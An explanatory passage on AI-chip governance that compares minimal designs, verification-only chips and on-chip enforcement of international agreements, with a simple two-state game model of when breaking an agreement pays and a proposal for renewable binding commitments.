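The US record supports using the minimal design for export controls, if the design includes signed credentials and a way to add up totals across chips. There is less support for making the code impossible to replace, because BIS had to correct its own rules within six months, and software for thousands of cooperating chips would surely need corrections too. A minimal design can still allow new code if enough approvers sign it, and auditors would then review occasional updates to a small program.

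The third position, which Petrie and colleagues favor for early versions, is to use the chips only for verification. Owners would choose which updates to install and which claims to prove, and governments could not stop a chip by withholding a signature.

Aarne and Petrie also think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. If one state breaks a verified agreement and others find out, they can immediately drop the restrictions too. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly learned to bypass its chips' restrictions could gain a lead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. It might even be able to block any update that would lift the restrictions on its rivals' chips.

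Aarne and Petrie illustrate this with a simple model of two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. Suppose losing the race is also worth nothing and the first state to break the agreement has a 75 percent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. Breaking it is then worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, before accounting for the risk of catastrophe. They conclude that a 10 percent risk could be enough to deter both states, though on these assumptions it would have to be just over 11 percent. If quick detection reduced the first state's chance of winning to 60 percent, breaking the agreement would be worth at most 0.9, so neither state would gain from it even with no risk of catastrophe.

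The argument holds only if states can detect violations quickly and have enough time to respond. If a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the agreement, verification would come too late. Aarne and Petrie don't currently find that plausible. They also acknowledge that enforced rules have advantages, since no state could abandon them overnight and weaker states would have a lasting say in how others use AI.

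Binding commitments offer some of the same protection without an outside rulemaker. Two states could each lock their chips into the same rules for a year and promise to renew the commitment three months before it ended. If one state missed the renewal date, the other would have three months' warning. The states could take turns committing a few chips at a time, so neither would have to commit all its chips first. This approach avoids forced updates, but the chips would still have to enforce the rules during that year, which requires the same on-chip checks and physical security as any other form of enforcement.
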